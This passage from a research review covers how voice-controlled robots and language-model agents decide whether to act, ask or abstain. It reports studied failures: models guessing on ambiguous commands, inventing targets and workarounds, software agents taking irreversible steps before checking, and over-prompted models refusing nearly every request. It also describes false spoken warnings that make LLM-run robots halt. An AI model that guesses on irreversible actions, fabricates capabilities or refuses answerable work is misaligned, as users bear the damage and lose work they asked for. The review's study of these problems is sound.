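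For the most serious harms, it hardly matters whether C is 10,000 or a million. In either case the machine can never justify acting on its own estimate, so under the formula it should always ask. If C is 10,000, with G at 1 and κ at 0.3, the threshold is about 0.99997. To show with 95% confidence that a machine's error rate is low enough to meet this threshold, a tester would need about 100,000 trials without a mistake, in conditions like those in the user's home. None of the recognisers or gates in these studies comes close to that standard.

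## Which actions should follow fixed rules, however sure the machine is?

For the most serious mistakes, the cost formula sets a threshold so high that no realistic test could show that a machine meets it. A fixed rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the machine's confidence. For example, a front door might unlock only after someone gives a PIN, however clearly the machine heard the request. In Latif and colleagues' main simulation, confirming every high-risk action worked slightly better than any of the thresholds. But the simulation labelled each action as high-risk or low-risk in advance. Actions in a real home don't come with labels, and a rule gives no protection against a high-risk action that someone has mislabelled as low-risk.

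### Sorting actions by risk

In the simplest method, the designer writes a table in advance, with playing music in one column and unlocking the door in another. People can read the table, test it and argue about it. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* uses a strict version of this idea in one of its two planning modes. The language model can choose only from a fixed set of functions that the designers have checked, so in that mode it can't write new motor commands.

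A table lists kinds of action, though, and harm often depends on the circumstances. "Put the cup in the bin" uses the same functions whether the cup is empty or holds someone's dentures. A sequence of actions can also be harmful even if the table permits each step. Fetching a bottle, unscrewing the cap and tipping the bottle over a bucket may each count as low-risk, even if the bottle contains bleach and the bucket contains a cleaner that reacts with bleach.

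A table of losses like Derner's lets the operator adjust the classes. A care home could assign a much larger loss to running a hot bath than a hotel would. Whoever fills in the numbers may guess badly, like the designer in Doshi and Roy's wheelchair simulation. An operator may also lower a number after a week of tiresome questions from the machine, although the danger hasn't changed.

A language model can judge each case as it comes up, and it might notice the dentures. In CATWAY, Derner's action gate, the model scores every instruction for risk. But the model may judge the request instead of the action it triggers. "Turn off the reading light" is a harmless request, and a model given only those words would have approved it in the Z20, the car whose assistant switched off the headlights. To catch that error, the model would have to examine the action about to run. A mistaken transcript can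 also mislead both the interpreter and the judge. If the recogniser drops "for ten minutes" from a command to turn on a heater, both receive an ordinary sentence.

Machines can also learn from experience which actions are hard to undo. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a model to predict which of two moments from the same recording came first. If a glass is whole in one image and in pieces in the other, the order is obvious, because broken glasses don't mend themselves. If a drawer is open in one and closed in the other, either could have come first. A prediction near 50% therefore suggests that the change is reversible, and one near 100% suggests that it isn't. An agent can use this estimate to reject actions above a chosen level of irreversibility. The team tested this in simulated tasks, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushing a box into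 a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

Later work connected such estimates to asking for help. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they could not recover from, such as having pushed an object off a table. If a robot still entered such a state, it called for a person.

The order of events in recordings is only a clue to reversibility, and it can be wrong in both directions. Assembling a bookcase looks irreversible if nobody in the recordings ever takes one apart. Unlocking a front door looks reversible because the recordings show people locking it again thousands of times and never show a burglar entering. Sending a message may look like no change at all, since nothing moves in front of the robot's camera.

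These methods fail in different ways, so a designer could combine them and let any one move an action into a stricter class, but let none move it into a looser one. The language model could then trigger a question about the dentures, but it could not waive the PIN for the front door. However, false alarms add up. If three methods each independently flag 5% of harmless actions, the machine will treat about 14% of harmless actions as risky.

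### Functions that ignore voice

The strictest rule is to give voice no control over a function. Pilots of the Eurofighter Typhoon, a fighter jet, use voice commands for many cockpit tasks, but they must use manual controls to release weapons or lower the landing gear. The designers kept these functions manual even though conditions for speech recognition are in some respects better there than in most homes. The pilot wears a microphone close to the mouth, has trained the system on his or her own voice, and sees or hears feedback after each command.

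A ban like this works only if it covers every way to trigger the action, including routines. A household might set up "good night" to lower the blinds, switch off the lamps and close the gas valve. A ban on voice control of the gas has to apply inside that routine too, so the action gate should enforce it.

A designer can often let voice commands work a control in only one direction, as Lynk & Co's update does for turning the headlights on. A home assistant could accept a spoken command to lock the door or close the gas valve, but require more evidence before unlocking the door or opening the valve. Which direction is safe still depends on the situation, since locking the door is dangerous if someone in pyjamas has just stepped out into the snow.

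### A second proof

Requiring a PIN still allows voice control, but ordinary speech is unlikely to contain the PIN. Amazon required a spoken PIN when it let Alexa unlock doors. Google's documentation for makers of smart-home devices describes two levels of extra check. A device can request either a "yes" to a question such as "Are you sure you want to open the garage?" or a PIN.

Requiring a four-digit code instead of a "yes" matters most when nobody was talking to the machine. The Portland Echo misheard background conversation as a "yes", but such conversation would almost never contain the right four digits. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, so a limit of three attempts keeps the risk at 0.03%.

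A PIN gives some evidence that the speaker is entitled to make the request, which a clear transcript can't do. That evidence weakens each time someone says the PIN aloud, because children, guests and anyone outside an open window can hear it. Typing it on a phone avoids this. But a PIN does little to show that the machine understood the request. Someone who asks to unlock the garage and hears only "say your PIN" will give the correct PIN even if the machine is about to unlock the front door. The prompt should name the action, as in "To unlock the front door, say your PIN."

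Spoken digits are a barrier for people whose speech is hard for machines to recognise. One recogniser had a 44% word error rate on some collections of impaired speech. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would get all four digits right only about 10% of the time, or about 27% of the time if three attempts were allowed. A recogniser that listens only for digits should do better, but the people who most need voice control will probably fail the check most often.

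### A word that commits

The speaker says a commit word, such as the robot arm's "execute", to release a command. An earlier version of the arm treated three seconds of silence as the end of a command, so a speaker who paused to think could set off half an instruction. With the commit word, the arm no longer has to infer from silence that a command is finished. The speaker can also correct a number before saying "execute", as in "move it fifty, sorry, fifteen centimetres", though the planner still has to work out which number the speaker meant.

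The arm averaged 98% in a small test with three speakers, but that figure is closer to the share of words recognised than to the share of commands recognised perfectly, so the test is weaker evidence than the 98% suggests. The paper gives word scores for 29 of the 30 commands, which makes 87 spoken commands across the three speakers. Ten of these, or roughly one in nine, had one word missing or wrong, although the recogniser detected "execute" every time.

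A commit word is good evidence that the speaker has finished and fairly good evidence that the speech was meant for the machine, but it gives no information about whether the machine heard the other words correctly. If the arm hears "rotate joint three to the fourteen-degree position, execute" when the speaker said "forty", it will make the wrong movement. As a separate safeguard, the arm's designers added a plan that the user can read and revise before the arm moves. In one demonstration, the user told the arm to swap the order of two actions, and it produced a new plan.

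People who say a commit word such as "execute" after every command may soon say it without thinking. Reserving the word for irreversible actions would keep it rare enough to make them pause, but they might then forget it when they need it.

### Why "stop" is different

PINs and commit words make an action harder to trigger by mistake. A stop command should be as easy to trigger as possible, because missing a real one is usually much worse than halting for no reason. Let p be the probability that someone really said "stop", S the harm that stopping would prevent, and N the harm from a needless halt. Halting is the better choice when pS is greater than (1 − p)N, or

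p > N/(S + N).

If a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a needless one, the robot should halt even when the probability that someone said "stop" is only about 0.1%. It should halt without asking a question or checking whose voice it heard, since a visitor may be the only person who can see a child's fingers in the way.

With a threshold this low, a nearby television would also halt the robot many times a day, and the owner might switch off the microphone. N should therefore include the risk that people disable a stop command that annoys them.

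When a robot is holding something dangerous, such as a pan of hot oil above a toddler, a needless halt could do as much harm as a missed "stop", and the threshold for halting rises to 50%. A robot lifting a patient out of bed should not freeze halfway, let alone cut the power to its arms. In these cases, "stop" should mean moving to the nearest safe state, such as putting the pan down on a clear surface or lowering the patient back onto the bed. Patient hoists in hospitals already have an emergency lowering function as well as a stop. The designer has to work out the safe state for each task in advance, because the robot won't have time to ask about it after hearing "stop".

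Even a simple spoken stop takes longer than a button. The robot arm's stop command bypasses the language model that plans its actions, but the arm took an average of 1.41 seconds to halt. An arm moving at a cautious 25 centimetres per second would travel 35 centimetres in that time. The recognition test also gives little evidence of how often the arm would miss the word. Each speaker said "Stop" once, and three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 63%.

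The arm's restart command is riskier than its stop command because the arm resumes when the user says "OKAY", a word people often use in conversation. Someone who has just freed a trapped sleeve might say "okay, that was close" and set the arm moving again. On industrial machines, releasing an emergency stop button only permits a restart, which the operator must then trigger with another deliberate action. Voice-controlled robots could follow the same principle by stopping for any voice but requiring a stricter check before they resume.

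People can also trigger false stops deliberately. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested four models controlling a simulated home robot. Short false warnings in the robot's audio could make all four halt. They then tried seven sets of written instructions as defences, including one that told the model to distrust audio and another that told it to wait for several warnings within a few seconds. Every defence that reduced false halts also weakened the response to real hazards. Some robots that no longer halted got stuck acknowledging the warnings instead of continuing their work.

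Requiring people to repeat a command delays the machine's response in an emergency. If saying "stop" three times takes two seconds longer than saying it once, the arm in the earlier example travels about 85 centimetres rather than 35. A frightened person may also scream or shout a name instead of repeating the word.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that a language model should not be the only judge of whether a spoken warning is genuine. They suggest safeguards outside the model, such as checking voices before the text reaches it and adding hardware interlocks, which physically block a movement. A voice check makes sense for commands that start something, but for the reason given above, the robot should not require one before it stops. In most homes, it is probably better to accept some false halts and let the owner restart the robot quickly. False halts are harder to accept when a robot is bringing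 someone a walking frame or medicine, so that robot may need another way to finish the job.

A physical stop control bypasses the speech system. Similarly, a standard in force since July 2026 requires Chinese electric cars to have a separate physical device that cuts the battery's high-voltage circuit with a single tap or a long press (Cao, 2026, *Stricter rules on battery safety put into force*). Earlier designs relied on software, which could fail in a crash.

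### China's rule on physical controls

GB 4094, the standard that Chinese regulators proposed shortly before the Z20 crash, also covers physical controls, though it mainly governs the symbols on a car's controls and warning lights. IGARR's *China* (2026), a summary by a Brussels institute that follows car regulation, lists new clauses on physical controls among the changes from the 2016 edition. The final version applies to 19 functions, according to The Next Web's *A rethink for China’s carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026). Each control needs a fixed position and a surface at least 10 millimetres square, and it must work when the power fails. AutoBuzz's *China says enough with touchscreens, mandates physical buttons from 2027* adds that the controls must be usable without looking and give feedback by touch or sound.

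It is unclear whether the 19 functions include the headlights. Electrek's *China is bringing buttons back to cars, ending trend led by Tesla* names ten of them, including turn signals, hazard lights, wipers and the gear selector, but not headlights. AutoBuzz lists "lighting", which could mean headlights or only turn signals and hazard lights. IGARR mentions changes to the requirements for high-beam controls and their symbols, but a rule about how to mark a control doesn't necessarily require the control to be physical.

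None of these reports mentions voice commands. As they describe it, the standard requires a physical control but doesn't forbid a spoken one for the same function. It could therefore help a driver recover from an error like the Z20's, if it covers headlights, but it wouldn't prevent the error. Lynk & Co's own update addressed prevention rather than recovery.

Reports also conflict on whether the standard is final and when it takes effect. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, reported that the draft was open for comment until 13 April 2026. In July, Electrek reported that regulators had finalised the standard that week. Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026), published on 17 August, still describes a draft open for comment. Twelve days later, The Next Web called it a mandatory standard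 and gave its number as GB 4094-2026. The year in that number suggests that the standard is final, because the draft had the placeholder "202X".

The most likely start date is 1 July 2027 for new models and January 2028 for models that already have approval. AutoBuzz gives transition periods of 13 and 19 months from the start date. The periods are probably right but counted from the wrong point, since they end in July 2027 and January 2028 if counted from June 2026. AutoTechInsight's *China plans to mandate physical controls for specific vehicle functions* gives 1 July 2026, which looks like an error or an abandoned plan, since all the later reports give 2027.

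European carmakers face a less strict version of this rule. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety, asks for physical controls for the indicators, hazard lights, horn, wipers and emergency call, but not the headlights. According to The Next Web, a car without these controls loses a star in Europe, whereas a car that breaks the Chinese rule cannot go on sale. Internet Info Agency reports that in Euro NCAP's simulated emergencies, drivers took 1.2 seconds to turn on the hazard lights with a button and 4.7 seconds with a touchscreen. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 97 metres in the extra 3.5 seconds. The comparison doesn't include voice, but it shows how much the form of a recovery control can affect the time people take to use it.

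A physical control must also be easy to find. The Next Web reports that in August 2026, China's market regulator oversaw a recall of four million cars whose emergency door releases were hard to find in the interior trim. The high-beam lever trick in Lynk & Co cars was similarly hard to find.

Two other Chinese measures may affect voice control more directly. Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026) describes draft rules that, from January 2027, would require carmakers to test virtual controls and new forms of interaction between people and cars before new models get approval. Voice assistants might count as either, although the report doesn't mention them. An inspection campaign that began in August also forbids carmakers from changing a car's technical parameters over the air after inspectors have sealed their test samples. This should stop carmakers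 from quietly removing a safeguard after testing, but it could also delay a repair like Lynk & Co's if regulators regard a voice lock as a technical parameter.

### What robot and machine standards require

Standards for emergency stops are designed around controls that a person works by hand or foot. ISO 13850, the international standard for these stops on machines, lists devices such as push-buttons, ropes, bars and foot pedals. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires emergency stop controls to be clearly visible and quickly accessible. A spoken word meets neither requirement, so a robot that needs an emergency stop under these rules could have a voice command in addition to a physical control, but not instead of one. Under the regulation, an emergency stop must also not create additional risks, and it should trigger protective movements where necessary. That fits the robot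 with the hot pan, which should put the pan down instead of freezing.

The regulation's ergonomics requirements mention speech. Where relevant, machines that work with some autonomy and change their own behaviour should respond to people appropriately, for example in words or gestures, and communicate what they are about to do and why. This would favour a robot that announces "I'm going to pour this into the sink" before doing so, but the requirements don't specify when the robot should wait for an answer.

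The regulation also requires that any control that could cause a hazard be designed to work only when someone operates it deliberately. On a factory machine, this might mean a collar around a button so that nobody presses it by accident. A commit word or PIN could serve the same purpose on a voice-controlled robot, though it is not yet clear whether inspectors will accept that reading.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, requires that wrong decisions by an autonomous robot do not create an unacceptable risk. The designer can meet this requirement by making the decisions more reliable, such as through better speech recognition, or by limiting what a wrong decision can do, such as by having the robot refuse voice commands to pour bleach. The designer has to decide how much of each the robot needs.

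Steinberg and Gal note that ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, which cover the physical safety of industrial and collaborative robots, do not address how false warnings can manipulate language models. The gap may extend well beyond speech. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concern physical safety, while fewer address standards and security. Sárosi also found that researchers' use of key safety standards lags behind the technology.

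### People who depend on voice

A rule that requires a button press may exclude the people who most need voice control. A woman paralysed from the neck down may rely on speech to let her carer in. If her door can't be unlocked by voice, she is safe from a misheard "unlock" but may be unable to let anyone in or get out during a fire.

One reply is that the rule should require independent evidence that the user can give without using a hand. A person with little movement may be able to press a switch with the head or a foot, or operate one by sipping and puffing through a tube. The switch only needs to signal "yes" after the machine has announced what it will do. Since the signal doesn't pass through the speech recogniser, the recogniser can't mishear it. The remaining risk is an accidental press, which a designer can reduce by requiring the user to hold the switch for a second, as some Chinese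 cars' high-voltage cut-offs do.

Gaze can serve the same purpose for people who can't operate a switch. An eye tracker detects where on a screen the person is looking. Because people look at many things they don't want to activate, these systems usually require the person to keep looking at a target for a set time. A longer time prevents more accidental activations but makes the system slower and more tiring to use. For unlocking a door a few times a day, a two-second look at a large "unlock" symbol seems tolerable. But the user must be facing the screen, so gaze is of little help to someone who has fallen.

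Another option is to announce the action and then wait, so that the user can cancel. Email programs that hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send" work this way. Suppose the machine is right with probability p, and the user cancels a wrong action in time with probability r. If the delay has a cost of d, the option is worth

pG − (1 − p)(1 − r)C − d.

With p at 0.95, G at 1, C at 100 and d at 0.1, acting at once is worth about −4. Waiting first is worth 0.35 if the user cancels nine mistakes out of ten. A question that always works is worth 0.7, so asking is better for most people. But for someone whose answers get through only half the time, a question is worth −0.05 under Latif and colleagues' formula, and waiting is better as long as the user cancels at least 82% of mistakes.

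That condition is hard to meet if the user can cancel only by saying a word that the recogniser often misses. The machine could instead treat any sound from the user during the delay as "cancel", because after a needless cancellation the user usually just has to ask again. The user would also need to respond only when something is wrong, which at p = 0.95 is once in 20 commands.

Unlike a question, a delay lets the machine act when nobody responds. If the Portland Echo had announced its message and waited for an objection, it would still have sent the recording, because the family seems not to have noticed it speaking. A machine should therefore use a delay only when it has good evidence that the user is present and listening, and only for actions that can wait, such as deleting files or placing an order. The woman who can't reach the lock needs the door to open immediately if the house is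 on fire.

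## Do robots run by language models ask when they should?

Robots run by language models mostly don't ask when they should. In recent tests, language models that plan for robots nearly always guessed when an instruction fitted several objects. Prompting them to hold back when in doubt greatly reduces the guessing, but in one study it also made them hold back when the request was clear. Nearly all of these tests used written instructions, so they provide little evidence about how models handle misheard words.

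### From a request to a movement

A language model produces text, so a robot that uses one needs a way to turn text into movement. In a common arrangement, the model receives the request, a description or picture of the room, and a list of skills such as "pick up", "go to" and "place". It writes the next step, such as "pick up the red cup", and separate software carries it out. A vision-language-action model instead takes in camera images and words and produces the motor commands itself.

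Neither arrangement makes the model stop when a request is ambiguous. If someone says "bring me the cup" and there are three cups on the table, "pick up the red cup" is a plausible next line, and the model can write it without comparing the three. It could write a question instead, but questions are probably rare in examples of robots at work. If the designer lets the model choose only from a list of physical skills, it can't ask.

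Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, call this pattern "Listen-and-Act". They taught a model to ask about ambiguous instructions, then trained it to move a robot arm, using recordings of one at work. The second round of training erased the model's ability to ask, even when it changed only part of the model. They solved this by freezing the planning part once it had learned to ask and training only the parts that produce movement. On 11 tasks with a real arm, such as pouring water from one of three cups, this robot did significantly better than existing systems.

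The model's own probabilities are hard to use for detecting doubt because they depend on how long each plan's description is. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token step has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token step has 0.35, so the longer step looks more doubtful only because of its length.

### KnowNo's cut-off

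Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Robots That Ask For Help* by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. In their system, KnowNo, the model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then scores each option by the probability that the model chooses its letter, and keeps those above a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

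The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses practice cases to decide how many options to keep. Suppose a designer wants the robot to succeed at least 80% of the time and has nine practice scenarios with known answers. In those nine, the model gave the right option scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. With N scenarios and a permitted failure rate of ε, the cut-off is the score in position

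(N + 1)(1 − ε),

counting from the highest and rounding up. Here that is position 8, so the cut-off is 0.30. In a new scenario of the same kind, the right option's score is equally likely to land in any of ten places among the nine old scores. In eight of those places it reaches the cut-off, so the robot keeps the right option at least 80% of the time.

In Ren and colleagues' example, someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the model scores the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal one 0.40, both pass the threshold and the robot asks which one to use. If the person specifies the plastic bowl and the scores are 0.85 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot acts.

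KnowNo used 400 practice scenarios and a slightly stricter cut-off, so that the promised success rate would hold for 99% of the practice sets a designer might collect. It scores a task with several steps by the lowest score among the correct steps. In tests on simulated and real robots, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than competing methods.

The guarantee holds only on average over all requests. A robot that succeeds in 95% of its tasks could still fail every time someone mentions bleach, if bleach rarely comes up. The guarantee also doesn't rule out confident mistakes. If the model gives the metal bowl 0.75 and the plastic one 0.15, the robot microwaves the metal bowl without asking, and this counts as one of the permitted failures.

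The guarantee also assumes that new requests resemble the practice ones, that people answer the robot's questions correctly, and that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. It doesn't limit the number of questions. If the model's scores contain little information, the cut-off falls until several options pass almost every time, and the robot meets the guarantee by constantly asking. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) reran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on its original 300 tasks, 170 of them ambiguous. The robot asked for help in 80% of cases and succeeded in 79%.

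For the most dangerous actions, a designer would not have enough practice scenarios. Using the simple rule above, the designer would need more than 33,000 to meet the 0.99997 threshold from the earlier example without keeping every option. With 400, the highest rate the designer could reach this way is about 99.75%.

### Fifteen plans for one command

Another way to detect uncertainty is to have the model plan the same command several times and compare the plans. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) does this 15 times, changing the examples in the prompt and the order of the listed objects each time. If someone says "pick a block" and there are three, one plan may name the yellow block, another the red and another the blue. The system represents each name as a point in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together, then averages the distances between the points. In the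 paper's example, the distances are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, which average about 2.2. A clear command should produce nearly the same plan every time, so its average should be near zero.

If the average is above a threshold, the model then checks whether the robot could do the task at all. If not, the system labels the command infeasible and can explain why. If so, it labels the command ambiguous and asks the user for the missing information. Asking "Which desk?" would be pointless if the robot had no way to wipe one. Park and colleagues set the threshold so that 80% of known clear commands fall below it, which means that about one clear command in five leads to a needless question or refusal.

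The best version of CLARA correctly labelled 71% of about 5,200 written commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots as clear, ambiguous or infeasible. The same language model was right 53% of the time when it was simply asked which label applied. With a real robot that handed objects to people, CLARA labelled 16 of 18 commands correctly.

The method's failures show the weakness of relying on consistency between plans. When someone told the cooking robot to "cook something delicious for me", the model's plans were so similar that the uncertainty score was 1.22, just below the threshold of 1.24, and the robot reached for the bacon without asking. Similar plans may mean only that the model keeps making the same guess. A misheard word is even harder to catch this way. If the speech recogniser has turned "fifteen minutes" into "fifty minutes", all 15 plans will probably use fifty minutes.

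### Rewarding useful questions

Designers can also train a model to ask. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and is rewarded for good ones. In their simulated homes, a user who wants a particular cup asks only for "the cup". The robot has to find all the cups and ask yes-or-no questions until it knows which one to fetch.

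The model earned rewards for finishing the task, completing intermediate steps and asking useful questions. It lost points if it asked more questions than necessary. A second language model, with complete information about the home, identified the useful questions in advance.

A model rewarded only for finishing tasks never succeeded, and one also rewarded for intermediate steps succeeded in 34.9% of tasks in new homes. Adding a reward for useful questions raised this to 89.8%. That model's success rate fell to 65.2% on new kinds of task that required more questions. GPT-4o, working from camera images without this training, had a success rate of 25.2% in new homes and 19.8% on the new kinds of task.

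The trained robot asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed. Versions that could ask more questions without a penalty succeeded more often, so a designer can choose how to balance a higher success rate against fewer questions. But the robot only fetched and placed objects, and a wrong guess never did lasting harm. For irreversible actions, the penalty for a mistake would have to depend on the damage, or the robot might learn to guess as readily when handling bleach as when handling cups.

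### When the robot can't do what it understood

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot arm first generates ten possible movements. Software called a world model predicts what the camera would see after each one. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then describes the predicted outcomes, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole", and chooses the one that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above".

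As in KnowNo, a calibrated cut-off determines which options remain. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot has probably understood the request but can't do it. It then asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the correction.

The difficulty is that the vision-language model tends to be overconfident. Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements use the right-hand hole. The model is then strongly inclined to accept one of them, although the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues have the model list the possible intentions first, and then judge how well each outcome fits each intention. The probability of an option y is

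P(y) = Σ P(y | θ) P(θ),

where θ stands for each possible intention. If the model thinks there is a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" gets about 0.1 instead of almost nothing. With this method, the prediction sets included the right options at least 85% of the time, which was the target, and led to fewer questions than the alternatives. When the model reasoned step by step instead, it often saw ambiguity everywhere and asked nearly every time.

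The team tested the system in simulation and on a real arm. When the arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, choosing movements without calibration raised its success rate by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but by only 15 for ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points for the ambiguous ones, which is only three more successes in 20 trials. The robot needed a person to take over for 6% of its movement steps, compared with 10% when someone watched it constantly and stepped in at will.

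Checking predicted outcomes is attractive for irreversible actions because a gate can reject "the robot pours the bleach into the sink" before the robot starts pouring. But the guarantee holds only if the predicted outcome matches what would really happen, so the gate can't prevent a spill that the world model fails to predict.

### Guessing and holding back

Benchmarks for this problem measure abstention, in which a model asks a question or declines instead of acting or answering. Ivanova and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks to test whether models can tell a clear instruction from an ambiguous one. In one pair, the robot should make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" in the clear version and "a mug" in the ambiguous one, and the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one. The tasks are text only, with the kitchen described as a list of objects.

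One study tested KnowNo and four other methods with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models. With most combinations of method and model, the robot asked almost always or almost never, whether it had the ambiguous or the clear version of a task. KnowNo-style methods should keep more options for the ambiguous version than for the clear one. The best did so in 44% of pairs according to the paper's table, though the text gives lower figures.

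Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a model's internal scores are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. The models, GPT in particular, scored their first choice much higher than the others, so there was often only one option above the cut-off. A much simpler method, in which the model labels its own answer "certain" or "uncertain", found the intended action more often than the conformal methods in most cases. These are old models, but the finding is a reason to test raw scores on difficult pairs like these before relying on them for an irreversible action.

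AmbiK's scoring can penalize a robot for being cautious. The robot is supposed to ask when the answer depends on the user's preferences, but not when common sense or safety knowledge should settle it, such as which plate can go in the microwave. The team accepts that an obvious question is less annoying when safety is at stake, but the scoring still counts it as a mistake, even though a designer worried about fires might prefer a robot that asks.

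In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models photographs from robot datasets with instructions that they should not simply carry out. The 6,069 instructions include requests for objects that aren't there, contradictions such as "give me the red wooden block without touching it", and requests that fit several objects. The best of six main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, refrained from carrying out the instruction in 39.0% of cases. Google's robot planner, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, did so in 16.5%.

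The six models did worst when several objects fitted the description. They held back in only 2.6% of these cases, compared with 41.3% when the object was missing. GPT-5.4 went ahead in all 420 of its ambiguous cases. Its most common failure across the benchmark was simply picking one plausible target, which it did in 964 cases. In another 430, it invented a target. It also made up ways around the robot's limits, such as squeezing an object to find out whether it was soft when the robot had no sense of touch.

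Some of these guesses would be sensible in a real home. If two red bowls look alike, few people mind which one the robot picks up, so a question would only waste their time. Turning off a monitor that is already off is also harmless. The benchmark treats these guesses the same as one that could ruin something, so its percentages don't show how often a robot would cause damage.

The standard prompt also included the instruction to "be concise and action-oriented" and didn't mention the option of holding back. When the team added a list of situations that call for abstention, the robot planner's abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% on a subset of 1,000 tasks, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. Adding examples raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%. The models could evidently recognise many of the problems but didn't treat them as reasons to stop until instructed to.

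The fix may be less easy than it looks. Every instruction in the benchmark calls for holding back, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,636 questions about indoor scenes that a robot could answer from what it had seen with 1,636 that it couldn't. An unanswerable question might be whether the bathroom floor is wet when the robot has never been in the bathroom, and a robot that says "dry" could cause a fall.

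The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined to answer 42.8% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 91.2% for people. When a question could refer to several objects, every model declined less than 11% of the time, while people declined 88.6% of the time. When the researchers had 50 people write 500 questions for a robot, 32.4% of the questions lacked information the robot would need.

A stronger prompt made one small model abstain on 75.9% of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%. But the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Since half the questions were unanswerable, a model that abstained at random would be justified 50% of the time. In a smaller test where a simulated robot could explore, a detailed prompt led the system to abstain on practically every question, answerable or not. Yeke and colleagues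 tested newer and stronger models, which may be better at judging when to abstain. Their test can't show whether they are, because it didn't give the models clear instructions.

Wu and colleagues also tried training a model on examples. It abstained on 83.3% of unanswerable questions, and 89.1% of its abstentions were justified. But it did just as well with random images, and a version without images did about as well. The model had learned that words such as "who" often appear in unanswerable questions, and wasn't using the scene at all. In a home, a clear command such as "put the cup on the table" may become ambiguous when there is a second cup, so designers should test the same words in different rooms.

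Extra reasoning didn't help in either study. Yeke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini held back in 14.2% of their cases without reasoning and in 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. They suggest that with more reasoning, a model finds more ways to make an impossible request look possible.

### Noticing the problem too late

A robot can recognise a problem and still do damage if it acts first. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found this in software agents. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, some agents cancelled before checking for a suitable seat. They then correctly reported that they couldn't rebook, but the traveller had already lost the original ticket.

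The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and an agent should complete one and hold back on the other. The detail may be information missing from the request, or something the agent can discover only while working, such as a failing tool or conflicting records. If a task involves changing something, the test checks both the agent's final message and the log of its actions, so an agent that acts when it should have held back fails even if it then apologises.

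An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't exceed 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

The flight example has a physical equivalent. Someone tells a robot to throw out the old medicine and fill the box with the new prescription. If the robot throws out the old medicine before finding out that the new prescription hasn't arrived, it is too late to ask. Liu and colleagues sort their software tools into those that look things up, those that check a condition and those that change something. A robot's action gate could use the same division and block an irreversible step until the robot has made every relevant check.

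The newest models in these benchmarks, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had been released by July 2026, and later ones may do better. But Liu and colleagues found that models' ability to hold back when they should was largely independent of their skill at completing tasks, so a designer shouldn't assume that a more capable model is also more careful. Larger models did somewhat better within the two families that Wu and colleagues compared, while size made little difference in the GPT-5.4 family. Derner's tests of CATWAY, which used newer small models, had more encouraging results for unsafe commands. The models rarely carried them out when the prompt listed how bad each mistake would be.

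### From written to spoken commands

The only one of these tests that used sound had no robot, and the tests with robots used written instructions.

| Work | Instructions | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Text | Simulated and real robots |
| Park and colleagues | Text | Simulated and real robots |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | Text | Simulated robot |
| Lin and colleagues | Text | Real arm |
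| Yuan and colleagues | Text | Simulated and real arms |
| Ivanova and colleagues | Text | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Text, with images | None for most questions, simulated robot for some |
| Yeke and colleagues | Text, with photographs | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Text | None, software tools only |
| *Pardon?* | Sound | None |

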